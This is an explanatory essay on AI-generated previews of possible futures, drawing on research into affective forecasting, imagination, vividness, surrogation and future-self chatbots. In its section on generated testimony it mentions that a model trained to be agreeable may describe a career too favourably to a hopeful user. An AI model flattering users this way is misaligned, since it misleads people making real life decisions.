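# AI-generated previews of possible futures: when they inform a choice and when they distort it

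## What a generated preview is, and why people might need one

A generated preview is an AI-made image, video, story or conversation that depicts how things might be if a person took a given option. A patient considering an operation can see an image of how their face might look afterwards. A student can talk to a chatbot that plays them at sixty. People have always imagined the futures they were choosing between, with help from friends, doctors and salespeople. AI systems can now produce detailed, personalized previews on request. Whether a preview helps someone choose depends on what people get wrong when they imagine futures unaided, and on whether the preview corrects those errors or adds to them.

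Suppose a forty-year-old office worker is thinking of retraining as a nurse. A table could give her the length of the course, the fees, the pay, the shift pattern, the share of students who finish and the share still nursing five years later. The last two figures are base rates, which measure how often an outcome occurs among people who chose the option. The table covers thousands of people, but it leaves out what working a night shift feels like.

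A former nurse could tell her that. Psychologists use the term surrogation for predicting one's own feelings from the report of someone who has had the experience. But she would be hearing from only one nurse, who worked on particular wards and then left. People who leave a job probably differ in relevant ways from people who stay.

A preview would add the worker herself. It could show her in the uniform, at the hospital she drives past every morning, and let her ask her older self whether she regrets the choice. But nobody has observed any of this. The table is based on records and the nurse's account on memory, while the preview is based on whatever the prompt and training data suggest, unless its maker has tied it to data about what happened to real students.

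### Four choices behind every preview

Whoever makes a preview has to settle four things, and the finished scene carries no trace of how they were settled:

- Which option to show. It might be nursing, and not physiotherapy or a better office job. A preview of one option without an equal preview of the alternatives is a one-sided preview.
- Which of its possible outcomes. She might qualify and stay, drop out in the second year, or qualify and leave with a bad back.
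- Which moment of life. Graduation day and a wet Tuesday six years in are both nursing.
- How attractively to show it, which covers the light, the music and how rested she looks.

A user who types "show me as a nurse" has chosen the career but left the system to decide how it turns out, which moment to show and how to style the picture. None of these choices has a neutral setting, even if the system picks at random. A company that wants users to like its pictures has a reason to favour appealing moments, such as graduation day.

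A single preview can show at most that an outcome is possible, not how probable it is. Suppose 60 of every 100 people who start the course are still nursing five years after it. A scene of the worker on the ward would look the same if the figure were 6. To convey the probability, the system would have to put the number beside the picture or show her many futures in the right proportions, with her not nursing in four of every ten. Calibration is the match between how often a system depicts an outcome and how often that outcome happens.

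A preview can also look realistic without matching what would happen. Its accuracy depends on knowing how things went for people like her, which a better image model does not supply. Adding detail can even make the whole scene less likely to come true. If a scene contains five independent details and each has an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Viewers presumably don't read every detail as a forecast, but nothing in the scene shows which details come from data and which ones the system invented.

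### What people get wrong about their own feelings

Without a preview, the worker has to predict how nursing would make her feel before she retrains, which psychologists call affective forecasting. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) summarised the research up to then. People are good at predicting whether an event will feel pleasant or unpleasant, but worse at predicting how strongly they will feel it and for how long. They usually overestimate both, an error called the impact bias. In one study, students predicted how happy they would be a year after a lottery put them in a desirable or an undesirable dormitory. They expected a large difference, but a year later the two groups were almost equally happy.

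One cause is focalism, the tendency to focus on the imagined event and forget the rest of life. Football fans predicting their mood after a big match think about the match and leave out the deadline at work and the car that needs fixing. When researchers had fans think through those other things first, their predictions became more moderate. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review by a research group that studies wellbeing, describes a similar error about places. People in California and the American Midwest reported nearly identical life satisfaction, but people in both regions predicted that Californians would be more satisfied because they were thinking about the weather.

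People also fail to foresee how they will cope with bad events. Wilson and Gilbert describe an experiment in which participants failed to get a desirable job. Ten minutes later, those who could blame a single capricious interviewer were less upset than those rejected by a whole panel, because one person's verdict is easier to explain away. Participants did not anticipate this difference. People explain away bad outcomes quickly and mostly without being aware of it, so they don't account for it when they predict how they will feel.

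A third error is projection, in which people exaggerate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones. Shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week. An office worker who is bored today may likewise assume she will want excitement just as much at fifty.

A preview may not help with any of this. It focuses on one event, because somebody picked one scene and left out the rest of the week. A scene of the first death on her ward would show the shock but not the months in which she came to terms with it. The maker of a preview could include the coping and the deadlines, but would have to do so on purpose.

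### The health evidence

Forecasting errors have the most serious consequences when they concern illness. Researchers have measured these errors on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). *Decision-making strategies* (Desmond, Brubaker and Ellner, 2013), a review of how patients decide, gives the two best-known comparisons.

| Condition | Rating by people living with it | Rating by people without it |
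|---|---|---|
| Dialysis (a machine filters the blood after the kidneys fail) | 0.56 | 0.39 (healthy people) |
| Colostomy (the bowel empties through an opening in the abdomen into a bag) | 0.92 | 0.80 (patients without a colostomy) |

The dialysis figures originated in *The utility of different health states as perceived by the general public* (1978). Sackett and Torrance asked a random sample of the public to rate written scenarios describing the limits that various conditions impose and how long they last. The ratings varied with the rater's own health. They also varied with the label attached to the disorder, which is a warning for anyone who writes or draws such scenarios.

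The 0.80 colostomy figure in *Whose Utilities for Decision Analysis?* (Boyd, Sutherland and colleagues, 1990) comes from patients who had received radiotherapy for rectal cancer and had no colostomy. So even people who had been through the same disease rated a colostomy lower than those living with one did. The researchers also questioned two groups of healthy people, but the common retelling of these figures as a contrast between patients and healthy people is not quite right.

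One method Boyd and colleagues used was the standard gamble, in which a person chooses between living with the condition for certain and a gamble that brings full health with probability *p* and death with probability 1 − *p*. Their rating is the *p* at which they find the two options equally good. Read this way, someone who rated life with a colostomy at 0.92 would accept up to an 8% risk of death to be rid of it, and someone who rated it at 0.80 would accept up to 20%. When the researchers used the different groups' ratings in a simplified choice between surgery and radiotherapy, the expected value of each treatment changed substantially.

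The physicians and surgeons in the study are the interesting group for present purposes. Like the patients who had colostomies, they rated the condition higher than the patients without one did. They specialised in treating the disease and had presumably watched many people live with the result. That suggests people can learn what a condition is like without having it, which is more or less what a preview would have to achieve. (Some of them also performed the operation, so their optimism may have had other sources.)

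How much of the gap is really a forecasting error? Some of it may come from how patients use the scale. In *Sensitivity and perspective in the valuation of health status*, dialysis patients gave higher values than students did to purely hypothetical health states. On the other side, Desmond and colleagues cite work in which the gap shrank once researchers drew people's attention to the ways they could adapt. Two further studies in the Happier Lives Institute review get around the scale problem at least in part:

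- On a mood scale from −2 to +2, haemodialysis patients averaged 0.7 and healthy people 0.8. Healthy people predicted that they would average −0.4 as patients. The patients erred too, predicting 1.2 for themselves if they were healthy.
- Kidney patients predicted that a transplant would raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100. A year after the operation, the same people reported a rise of 15.

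People therefore expect illness to be worse than it is and cures to be better than they are. Wilson and Gilbert noted that people may turn down an operation they need because they underestimate how well they would adapt to an ostomy bag, or be too willing to have cosmetic surgery because they overestimate the joy it would bring.

### The dispute over the size of the bias

Some researchers doubt that people forecast their feelings this badly. In the usual experiment, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some days after it. Later, they ask how happy people feel in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that participants were answering two different questions. People who have just imagined an election might predict how they would feel *about the election* rather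 than in general.

They tested this with 394 students who favoured one of the two candidates in the 2008 US presidential election. The students made predictions three weeks before the vote and reported their feelings within three days after it. When the later question was general, the familiar bias appeared, and John McCain's supporters in particular were far happier than they had predicted. The students' predictions were about right when the later question was about Barack Obama's victory. The correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.89 with the specific question and 0.30 with the general one. The 0.89 somewhat overstates the students' accuracy, because it pools both camps, and anyone could have predicted that the two would feel differently about the result. But the average errors were also smaller with the specific question.

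In a second group of students, at least three quarters of those asked the general question said they had taken it to be about the election. In a third experiment, on exam grades, adding two questions that clarified the meaning reduced the overestimate of disappointment by two thirds. Levine and colleagues then pooled 84 earlier studies and measured overestimation in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. When researchers asked after a delay, overestimation was 0.80 for a general question and 0.37 for a specific one. When they asked straight after the event, it was 0.16 for a general question and −0.01 for a specific one.

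Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis left out studies that contradicted its claim, misclassified others, miscoded some, and combined conditions designed to produce opposite effects. Their corrections changed the −0.01 to 0.50 and the delayed 0.37 to 0.53, which would mean that people overestimate even their feelings about the event itself.

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, defended their coding and ran a new experiment on what counts as "straight after". People who had read a summary of an article about a child's death predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it, and averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Readers of the full article averaged 4.33 when asked immediately, which was not reliably different from the prediction. Those who watched a neutral two-minute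 video before being asked averaged 2.93, a large bias in the prediction.

The coding dispute is hard for an outsider to settle, but the two sides disagree about less than the titles suggest. Both accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect how they feel in general once some time has passed. They disagree about whether people can predict how they will feel while thinking about the event.

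Later work mostly supports the view that they can. The study closest to the nursing decision, *Using emotion to guide decisions* (Carlson, Levine and colleagues, 2023), followed 178 medical students through the process that assigns graduates to hospital training programmes. Students predicted the intensity of their happiness in the week after the result almost exactly, forecasting 7.64 on a nine-point scale and reporting 7.53. They overestimated how long it would last, expecting to spend about 69% of the day in a happy mood and reporting 62%. Students whose intensity forecasts were more accurate were also more satisfied with their programmes three months in, but the statistical model explained only 8% of the differences in satisfaction, and students who were worse at forecasting how often they would feel happy were more satisfied as well. The students were also forecasting how they would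 feel about getting the news, not about working on a ward.

In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) asked 209 people each evening how they would feel the next day, then compared the forecasts with ratings people made during that day. People could tell which days would be better or worse than usual for them, and their average errors were at most 6 points on a 100-point scale. Forecasts for a whole week were less accurate. People overestimated their negative feelings by 8 to 16 points, depending on whether the researchers compared the forecasts with end-of-week recollections or with ratings made in the moment.

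People also err in different directions when they predict their feelings. *Divergent directions of bias* (Feng and Lu, 2026) compared 34 students with 34 people over 65 and found that the students overestimated their future positive feelings, while the older group underestimated theirs. The study is small, but it suggests that making every preview a bit gloomier wouldn't fix the problem.

If this is roughly right, the office worker can already imagine how proud she would be at graduation, but she is likely to misjudge how large a part of her life that pride would be. A preview of graduation day would add detail to what she can already imagine. It would not correct that misjudgment and could make it worse. A preview of an ordinary week in her sixth year would be harder to sell but more useful to her.

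### When a preview informs and when it distorts

A preview *informs* when it brings a person's beliefs about every option closer to what would happen and lets them decide how much each outcome matters. It *distorts* when it changes their choice without meeting both conditions. The second condition matches the purpose of medical decision aids, which set out options, outcomes and probabilities so that patients can choose by their own values. Some previews neither inform nor distort, because they leave the person's beliefs and choice unchanged.

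The definition has to say "every option" because correcting someone's estimate of only one option can make her comparison less accurate. Suppose the office worker expects to rate her life at 5 out of 10 as a nurse and at 4 if she stays put, when the truth is 7 either way. She leans towards nursing by one point, though the two lives would be equally good. An accurate preview of nursing then raises her estimate of it to 7, and her lean grows to three points. The preview contained no falsehood, but by this definition it distorted her choice because it left her further from the right comparison. An equally accurate preview of the office job would have raised her other estimate to 7 and removed the lean.

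Nobody can observe her life under both options, so "what would happen" has to mean the best available estimate, based on what happened to people like her who chose each one.

The definition is hard to apply in two kinds of case. One is a false preview that leads to a good choice. For example, a patient might rate life with a colostomy at 0.80 and be inclined to refuse the surgery. He then watches a generated film in which the bag never leaks and he never has to think about it. His rating rises to 0.95, he has the operation and he does well. People who live with a colostomy rate it at 0.92, so his estimate has moved closer to theirs, from 0.12 below to 0.03 above. A doctor who cares about results could reasonably ask what was wrong with showing him the film.

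But he now holds false beliefs about leaks and daily care, which are also part of what would happen. He will learn the truth after the operation, too late to use it in his decision. A film of someone dealing with a leak and then going to work might well have raised his rating just as far without giving him false beliefs. The cheerful film distorted his choice, and he was lucky that his rating ended up near the right answer, since whoever made the film had no way of knowing it would. If a patient had already rated the condition at 0.92, the same film could only have pushed his rating too high.

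A preview can also be true but unrepresentative. Suppose a system builds its nursing preview from the diary of a real nurse who has loved the job for twenty years, and changes only the face. After watching it, the office worker raises her estimate of her chance of still being a nurse after five years from 50% to 95%. If the base rate is 60%, her error has grown from 10 percentage points to 35, even though every scene really happened.

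But the same preview could inform a friend of hers who thought that almost everyone quits and put the chance of not quitting at 10%. If he says 50% after watching, his error has fallen from 50 points to 10, so the preview informed him, at least on that question. Inspecting the footage therefore can't settle whether a preview informs or distorts. Somebody has to ask viewers what they believe about each option before and after they watch, and compare their answers with what happened to the people who took those options.

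## What imagining an outcome does to a choice: the laboratory experiments

Psychologists were studying how picturing the future affects choices long before AI systems could generate previews of it. In the simplest experiments, researchers asked participants to imagine living through one of their options, which psychologists call episodic simulation, and then recorded what they chose. Participants received no new facts, so any change in their choices came from the imagining. An AI-generated preview adds vivid detail, and a chatbot may also speak as someone who has supposedly lived through the outcome. Each of these additions has its own body of research.

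### Imagining one option and not the other

The best-known early result comes from an experiment that Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter published in 1982. They ran it in Tempe, Arizona, when cable television was still new there. Students went door to door, describing the benefits of cable to some householders and asking others to imagine themselves enjoying the same benefits. When the cable company later offered subscriptions, about 20% of those who had only heard the description signed up, compared with 47% of those who had imagined using the service.

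Enz and Tamir (2025), in *Imagine Before You Decide*, tested the idea more systematically in six studies. They first asked adults about a personal decision they would soon make. A week later, people were more likely to choose the options they had spent more time imagining. People may simply have imagined what they already wanted, so in the next two studies the researchers had participants imagine one particular option before choosing. That option gained a small but statistically significant advantage. The last three studies were laboratory experiments with options that people had initially liked equally. Students chose between real snacks and adults between online videos, and both groups favoured the option they had been told to imagine.

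We can measure this effect as *pull*, the share of people who choose an option after seeing its preview minus the share who choose it after seeing only the rival's preview. Pull can also be calculated when people imagine the options instead of seeing previews. Suppose, for illustration, that 55 of every 100 people pick whichever of two equally liked snacks they have just imagined. Then 55% choose pretzels after imagining pretzels and 45% choose them after imagining crisps, so the pretzels have a pull of 10 percentage points.

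Imagining only one of the snacks seems to distort the choice. If it simply helped people consult their own tastes, some would find they wanted the snack more than they had thought, and others less. Because the snack each person imagined was chosen at random, these changes should roughly cancel out, and they didn't. Imagining a snack might instead correct a tendency to underrate anything one hasn't pictured. But people would then still underrate the other snack, so their comparison would be skewed, like the office worker's after an accurate preview of only nursing.

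Enz and Tamir caution that imagining a bad option might also make people more likely to choose it. They say it is unclear what happens when someone imagines several options. These experiments therefore do not establish that showing every option, the obvious remedy, would correct a one-sided preview.

### Why an imagined future gains ground

Enz and Tamir set out their explanation in an earlier commentary, *Simulation does not just inform choice, it changes choice* (2023). They accept the ordinary view that people imagine an option, notice how it makes them feel, and choose accordingly, but argue that the act of imagining has two further effects that don't depend on the feeling.

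Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In an experiment by Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), people who imagined catching a disease with easily pictured symptoms then thought they were more likely to catch it. When the symptoms were hard to picture, imagining the disease could lower their estimate. People who repeatedly imagine the same social encounter find it increasingly plausible, whether they imagine it going well or badly. Gaesser, Keeler and Young (2018) list nine earlier papers in which vividly imagining an event raised its perceived likelihood.

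Imagining one option also makes the alternatives harder to think of. Someone who studies a list of fruits and then practises recalling only the apples and grapes gets worse at remembering the oranges. Similarly, people who have built up a detailed case for one option struggle to come up with support for another. People also tend to start by imagining the options they already favour, so Enz and Tamir expect a feedback loop in which people imagine a preferred option more and come to prefer it more as a result.

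A preview could therefore make an outcome seem more likely without giving any evidence that it is. The disease experiment suggests that people sometimes judge a future less likely because it is hard to picture. An image generator removes that difficulty for any future someone can describe in a sentence, including very unlikely ones.

Feelings probably also play a part. In *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error* (2025), participants imagined episodes with various people, some more pleasant than others. Afterwards, they preferred the people from the more pleasant episodes. Their liking for those people had risen, while their liking for the others had not changed. The researchers propose that the brain learns from the gap between how good it expected an imagined episode to be and how good the episode turns out to be, much as it learns from real rewards. If they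 are right, a pleasant preview could teach someone to like an option even though the experience was only imagined.

The moment that people imagine can matter too. In *Pleasure or Health?* (2020), some participants imagined eating chocolate cookies and others imagined having eaten them. All then chose between a chocolate bar and grapes. Of those who imagined eating the cookies, 65% chose the chocolate bar, compared with 31.8% of those who imagined having eaten them. The percentages and the test statistic imply groups of only about 20 people, and a parallel comparison with a banana showed no reliable difference, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The maker of a nursing preview also has to choose which moment to show, such as graduation day or an ordinary day six years later.

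### How large the effect is

The effect in the cable experiment works out at roughly 0.7 standard deviations, but most later effects have been smaller. *From Mentally Doing to Actually Doing* (Ceylan, Diehl and Wood, 2023) pooled four decades of experiments that prompted people to imagine consuming something pleasant, such as a meal or a holiday. Across 148 comparisons, the prompts raised behavioural responses by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, just under the 0.2 that counts as a small effect.

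Most of those responses were stated intentions to buy or do something. The average effect in the 32 comparisons that measured behaviour was 0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.45). Because the interval includes zero, this result doesn't show that imagining changes what people do on average, but it doesn't rule out a substantial effect either.

The effect of imagining an outcome varies with who does it and how often. The average effect was 0.47 for members of the general public tested in person, 0.13 for students, and a statistically insignificant 0.07 for people recruited on an online work platform. Ceylan and colleagues suspect that online participants put little effort into imagining. If so, a generated preview may affect them more than imagining did, because the system produces the picture for them. Repeating the exercise in one sitting made people less likely to act, presumably because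 they got used to the idea. Repeating it over several weeks had a very large effect of 0.99, but that figure comes from only ten comparisons. The researchers' examples are of exercise and healthy snacks, so the result may not carry over to other choices.

The evidence on weightier choices is thinner. In a Duke University dissertation, *Features of imagination that contribute to value-based decision making* (Juarez, 2022), younger adults more often chose to wait for a larger sum of money when a cue reminded them of a future event they had imagined, but older adults did not. Imagining past successes or failures did not clearly affect these choices. In a pilot study on careers, people who got more enjoyment from imagining a career also preferred it more, but that doesn't show which caused which. Juarez concluded that imagination had "relatively small and inconsistent effects" overall.

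The experiments suggest that picturing one option tends to sway people towards it, especially when the choice is close and the stakes are low. Whether it would also sway a major decision, such as whether to retrain as a nurse, is still mostly guesswork.

### Whether vivid messages persuade more

A generated preview is usually more vivid than a daydream. Under Nisbett and Ross's standard definition (1980), information is vivid to the extent that it is emotionally interesting, concrete enough to call up images, and close to the person in time, space or sensory experience. An image of the office worker in uniform, at a hospital she passes every day, meets most of that definition.

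Experiments have not consistently shown that vivid messages persuade better than plain ones, although advertisers and health campaigners have long assumed that they do. Blondé and Girandola (2016) trace the debate in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*. Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". In 1988, Collins, Taylor and colleagues suggested why people believe in it anyway. Participants in two experiments rated vivid versions of a message as more persuasive, but those versions did not change their attitudes any more than plain versions did.

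If that finding holds for previews, we can't learn whether a preview influenced users by asking them. But the evidence is slight. The result from Collins and colleagues that Blondé and Girandola included in their analysis came from 33 students. The estimated effect on attitudes was −0.11, with a margin of error from about −0.8 to almost 0.6.

Vividness can also make a message less persuasive. Frey and Eagly (1993) gave 171 students an editorial written in either concrete or abstract language, and the concrete version was less persuasive by 0.46 standard deviations. Frey and Eagly argued that the vivid material had distracted people from the argument. A preview of a hospital job could do the same if the viewer remembers the light in the corridor and forgets to ask about the shifts.

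Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments, with 7,575 participants, that randomly assigned people to a vivid or a plain version of a message. Compared with the plain versions, the vivid ones moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. An effect of 0.31 means that if half the people who saw the plain version were above some level of enthusiasm, about 62% of those who saw the vivid version would be.

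These averages are probably too high. When the researchers removed outliers, the effect on attitudes fell to 0.17 and the effect on intentions to 0.22. They describe the findings as unchanged, but only the direction and statistical significance stayed the same, while the effects shrank by almost half. They also had to drop 30 of 57 eligible articles because they could not get the full text or the necessary data, and they left out studies that reported a non-significant result without the underlying averages. Excluding non-significant results tends to raise the average. The researchers concluded from a formal test that publication bias was unlikely, but this seems too confident, because the test fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07 and 0.09) and the plots they used to look for missing unfavourable studies were lopsided.

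The effects also varied a lot between experiments, and Blondé and Girandola looked for reasons:

- Vividness had more effect in studies where people remembered more of the message. Only eight studies measured this alongside attitudes.
- It had more effect on attitudes when people came up with more positive thoughts about the message (six studies), and when the topic was positive, such as a product for sale, rather than a disease.
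- Personal testimony had a larger effect on intentions than other kinds of vividness did, though only five comparisons tested it.
- It made no detectable difference whether the vivid details were relevant to the argument. Several researchers had expected irrelevant details to backfire.

If an imagined future comes to mind more easily, its effect on judgment may depend on memory. Reyes, Thompson and Bower (1980) found that vivid information had no influence on judgments straight away but did after a delay. Shedler and Manis (1986) found that photographs made arguments easier to recall and also shifted people's judgments, but their statistical model provided no evidence that the recall had caused the shift. Whatever the role of recall, a test of previews that asks viewers for an immediate decision may miss an effect that appears a week later.

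Knowing these conditions probably would not let a designer predict what a given preview will do. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers of persuasive messages face, such as whether to tell a story. Two forms of a message typically differed in persuasiveness by about 0.2 standard deviations (a correlation of about 0.10). The review also calculated prediction intervals, the ranges where the next study's result is likely to fall. These typically included both positive and negative values, even when researchers specified several conditions that were supposed to favour one form, so the form that persuades better on average may well persuade worse in the next study.

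They stress, though, that a small difference between two messages doesn't mean either message is weak, since both could be very persuasive. This caution applies to the vividness research, which mostly compares a vivid message with a plain one. A shopper or voter who sees a preview may otherwise have seen nothing about that option, and the difference between seeing a preview and seeing nothing could be larger.

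### From still pictures to moving ones

Most of the vividness experiments used printed words and photographs. The older technologies most similar to generated previews are augmented reality, which places a virtual object in a live view of the user's surroundings, and product images that users can rotate. Ceylan and colleagues found 20 comparisons between these dynamic visuals and ordinary high-quality pictures. The dynamic visuals raised behavioural responses by 0.40, which was more than the gain from replacing a poor still picture, or none, with a good one.

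The table lists the main averages. The last column shows how many of every 100 people would be above a given level with the vivid version or the prompt to imagine, if 50 of every 100 in the comparison group were above it.

| Comparison | Source | Effect (standard deviations) | Number out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid or plain message, attitudes | Blondé and Girandola | 0.31 (0.17 without outliers) | 62 (57) |
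| Vivid or plain message, intentions | Blondé and Girandola | 0.39 (0.22 without outliers) | 65 (59) |
| Prompt to imagine or none, intentions and behaviour | Ceylan and colleagues | 0.19 | 58 |
| Prompt to imagine or none, behaviour only | Ceylan and colleagues | 0.13 (not significant) | 55 |
| Words and picture together, or one of them | Ceylan and colleagues | 0.25 | 60 |
| Dynamic visuals or still picture | Ceylan and colleagues | 0.40 | 66 |

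These figures are easy to misread as sales increases. In an article for estate agents, *Turning Thoughts into Action through Mental Simulation* (2026), the same three researchers write that 360-degree home tours yield "roughly a 16% boost" beyond purely visual prompts. This is the step from 50 to 66 in the last row, which measures how far the average person moves up the ranking of the comparison group, not a 16% increase in sales.

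Still, a small shift can change many choices when a system shows previews to many people. Suppose a million people are evenly split between two options, and a vivid preview of one option moves their preferences toward it by 0.17 standard deviations, the lower of the two estimates for attitudes. If they act on those preferences, about 70,000 of them choose differently, though no individual could tell whether the preview had changed their choice.

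None of these experiments used an AI-generated scene showing the participant's own face. Such a scene would probably be more engaging than a photograph of a stranger, but this field's record is a good reason to test that before relying on it.

### Asking someone who has been there

An older way to find out about a possible future is to ask someone who has lived it, a method called surrogation. Daniel Gilbert, one of the psychologists behind the research on the impact bias, tested it with three colleagues in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009).

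In one experiment, described in Time, women at a university each went on a five-minute speed date with a male student. Before the date, some of the women saw the man's photograph and a short profile with details such as his age, height, home town and favourite film, book and food. The others saw only the rating, from 1 to 100, that another woman had given her own date with the same man. Each woman then predicted how much she would enjoy the date. Those who saw only the rating made more accurate predictions. Thirty-three women took part and the analysis covers 25, presumably because the rest only supplied ratings.

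In the other experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them. Here too, those who knew only how another student had reacted predicted their feelings more accurately than those with information about the event itself. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) put the gain in accuracy at 30 to 60%.

Participants didn't believe it. Both they and independent judges thought that information about the event would produce the better predictions.

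Another woman's bare rating was a better guide than a photograph and a profile. The Harvard Crimson's *Psych Study Investigates Predictors of Happiness* attributes this to people imagining the features of an event that are certain and leaving out those that are merely likely. A woman looking at a profile can picture a tall man who likes a certain film, but she doesn't picture the awkward silence in the third minute. The other woman's rating already reflects that silence because she sat through it. Her rating also avoids focalism, the tendency to focus on the part of an event that comes to mind, because she was there for all of it.

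The experiments have limits. They were small and concerned brief events, so Harvard Magazine's suggestion that the finding applies to an eight-day cruise is an extrapolation. The surrogates were fellow students who had just had the experience and had little time to forget or reinterpret it. Participants got either the rating or the description, so the results don't show how people would do with both, as they usually have outside a laboratory.

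How well surrogation should work depends on how much people's reactions vary. Suppose people's enjoyment of the same event varies around a common average with a standard deviation of σ. One surrogate's report will typically miss your own reaction by √2 × σ, because you both differ from the average. If you average the reports of *n* surrogates, chosen at random from people like you, the typical error is σ × √(1 + 1/*n*). With σ at 15 points on a 100-point scale, the error is about 21 points for one surrogate, 16 for ten, and 15 for a thousand. It never falls below 15, because adding surrogates doesn't remove your own difference from the average.

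Surrogation therefore beats imagination when people react similarly to an experience, or when their own forecasts are bad. Most people would probably find the same man dull on a five-minute date. People differ far more in how much they like nursing, so a single nurse's opinion is a weaker guide. The office worker would do better to hear from twenty people who started the course in the same year, including those who dropped out.

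### Why generated testimony is not surrogation

Suppose a chatbot writes, in the voice of a sixty-year-old nurse, that the nights were hard but she would do it all again. This has the form of a surrogate's report, with a first-person, past-tense account and a verdict on a whole career, but nobody lived the career it describes. A prompt and training data produced the verdict, whereas the woman's rating of her speed date was useful because the date itself, including the awkward silence, had caused it.

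A serious counterargument is that the chatbot's account may amount to an average of thousands of surrogates, since language models learn from text by enormous numbers of people, including many real nurses. By the arithmetic above, that average should be better than one real nurse. Someone could test this by having the system generate a thousand simulated nurses, asking each one how satisfied she is and whether she stayed, and comparing the answers with a survey of people who actually trained as nurses. If the two distributions matched, there would be some reason to trust the system as a summary of other people's experience.

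Without such a check, there are reasons to doubt the generated accounts. People who write about their jobs online are not a random sample of those who do them. The developer may also have trained the model to be agreeable, which could lead it to describe a career too favorably when the user hopes to hear good things. Even if the thousand generated nurses were accurate on average, a user normally sees only one of them, and that one may be far from the average.

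A generated character's personal details don't help either. In the speed-dating experiment, women given the photograph and profile predicted their enjoyment less accurately than women given another woman's enjoyment rating. A preview mostly supplies details like those in the photograph and profile, such as faces, places and particulars that are easy to picture. The useful part of a surrogate's report was how much she had enjoyed the experience, which in a generated character's report is invented.

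People are unlikely to notice the difference without help. Judging by Gilbert's participants, someone offered either the average satisfaction rating of 500 former students or a ten-minute conversation with a simulation of herself as a nurse would expect to learn more from the conversation. The conversation may also persuade her more, since testimony was among the more persuasive kinds of vividness in Blondé and Girandola's analysis. A developer could combine the two by having the character pass on what real nurses reported, with the numbers and the source shown. The character would be presenting other people's experience and should not claim to have any of its own.

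## Talking to a future self about a career or a degree

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and several other institutions have built systems that let people talk with a future-self avatar, an older version of the user who describes a life already lived. In 2025 they tested whether such conversations change what young people plan to do with their lives. The idea comes from research on retirement saving, in which people saw only a picture of their older selves.

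### From aged photographs to a chatbot

People differ in how connected they feel to the person they will be in thirty years. Psychologists call this connection *future self-continuity*, and people who have more of it tend to save more money. Hal Hershfield of the University of California, Los Angeles and his colleagues tried to strengthen the connection by showing people pictures of their own faces grown old.

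*Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024) recounts that people who saw a realistic rendering of their older selves in virtual reality became more willing to choose a later payment over an immediate one. College students who saw aged avatars of themselves several times a day allocated more money to saving and scored higher on a later finance quiz. Bank customers who saw images of their future selves were 16% more likely to pay into a retirement account. That increase is relative, so if 50 in every 1,000 customers would have paid in anyway, the images would have brought in another eight.

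An aged photograph shows the viewer only as an old person, which they will probably become whatever they choose, and leaves out how any job or degree turned out. These studies suggest that seeing an older face can make people give more weight to their later years, but they don't show that it helps anyone choose between two careers.

The Future You chatbot gave each user's older self a biography. Users aged 18 to 30 described the high and low points of their lives and what they hoped to have by age sixty. Software aged their portrait, and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model from 2022, wrote the older self's memories. For someone who hoped to teach biology in Boston, it wrote a memory of helping a struggling student pass the class. The prompt described the older self as "a successful" member of the hoped-for profession, and another prompt called for the happiest family stories of the past thirty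 years. But the character also had to mention that the future might turn out differently.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested the chatbot on 344 people, 73 of whom talked to their simulated older self for 10 to 30 minutes. The others used a generic chatbot, only filled in the life-story questionnaire, or did neither. On a seven-point scale, anxiety fell by 0.68 points among those who talked to their older self and by 0.12 among users of the generic chatbot, but the difference was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). Future self-continuity rose by 0.42 points with the older self, 0.06 with the generic chatbot and 0.22 with the questionnaire alone, so about half of the gain may have come from answering the questions. Optimism and concern for future consequences did not differ reliably between the groups.

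More than 60,000 people in 190 countries have since used the system, according to MIT Media Lab. But the trial measured participants' feelings, and none of them had to choose between two futures.

### How the 2025 system builds a future self

Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, tested older selves who had each taken a particular option. The system works in six steps:

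1. The participant describes a decision they expect to face in the next year, in the form "Should I do A or B?", and indicates which way they are leaning.
2. They answer questions about the work, family life, money and lifestyle they hope to have in thirty years.
3. They upload a photograph. Google's image model Nano Banana ages the face by thirty years, and a program called LivePortrait animates it.
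4. They read a standard paragraph aloud, and the voice-cloning service ElevenLabs copies their voice.
5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, writes memories for the older self, a first-person account of the thirty years after taking the option. The account covers achievements, everyday feelings and a sense of purpose. It also includes lines about having once wondered whether the choice was right.
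6. The participant talks aloud with the animated face, which answers in their own cloned voice and draws on the generated memories. The older self who became a doctor wears a lab coat in front of a clinic.

The 192 participants were aged 18 to 28, lived in the United States and brought their own decisions. Of these decisions, 71 were about education, 50 about careers and 32 about moving. One person was choosing between medical school and trading currencies full time, and another between law school and starting a family.

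### Futures that all turn out well

The prompts made every path end happily because Poonsiriwong and colleagues wanted users to picture "the best realistic version of each path" without the system judging which path was better. Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?* (2026) reports that the team also wanted to protect users, because imagining bad futures can increase distress.

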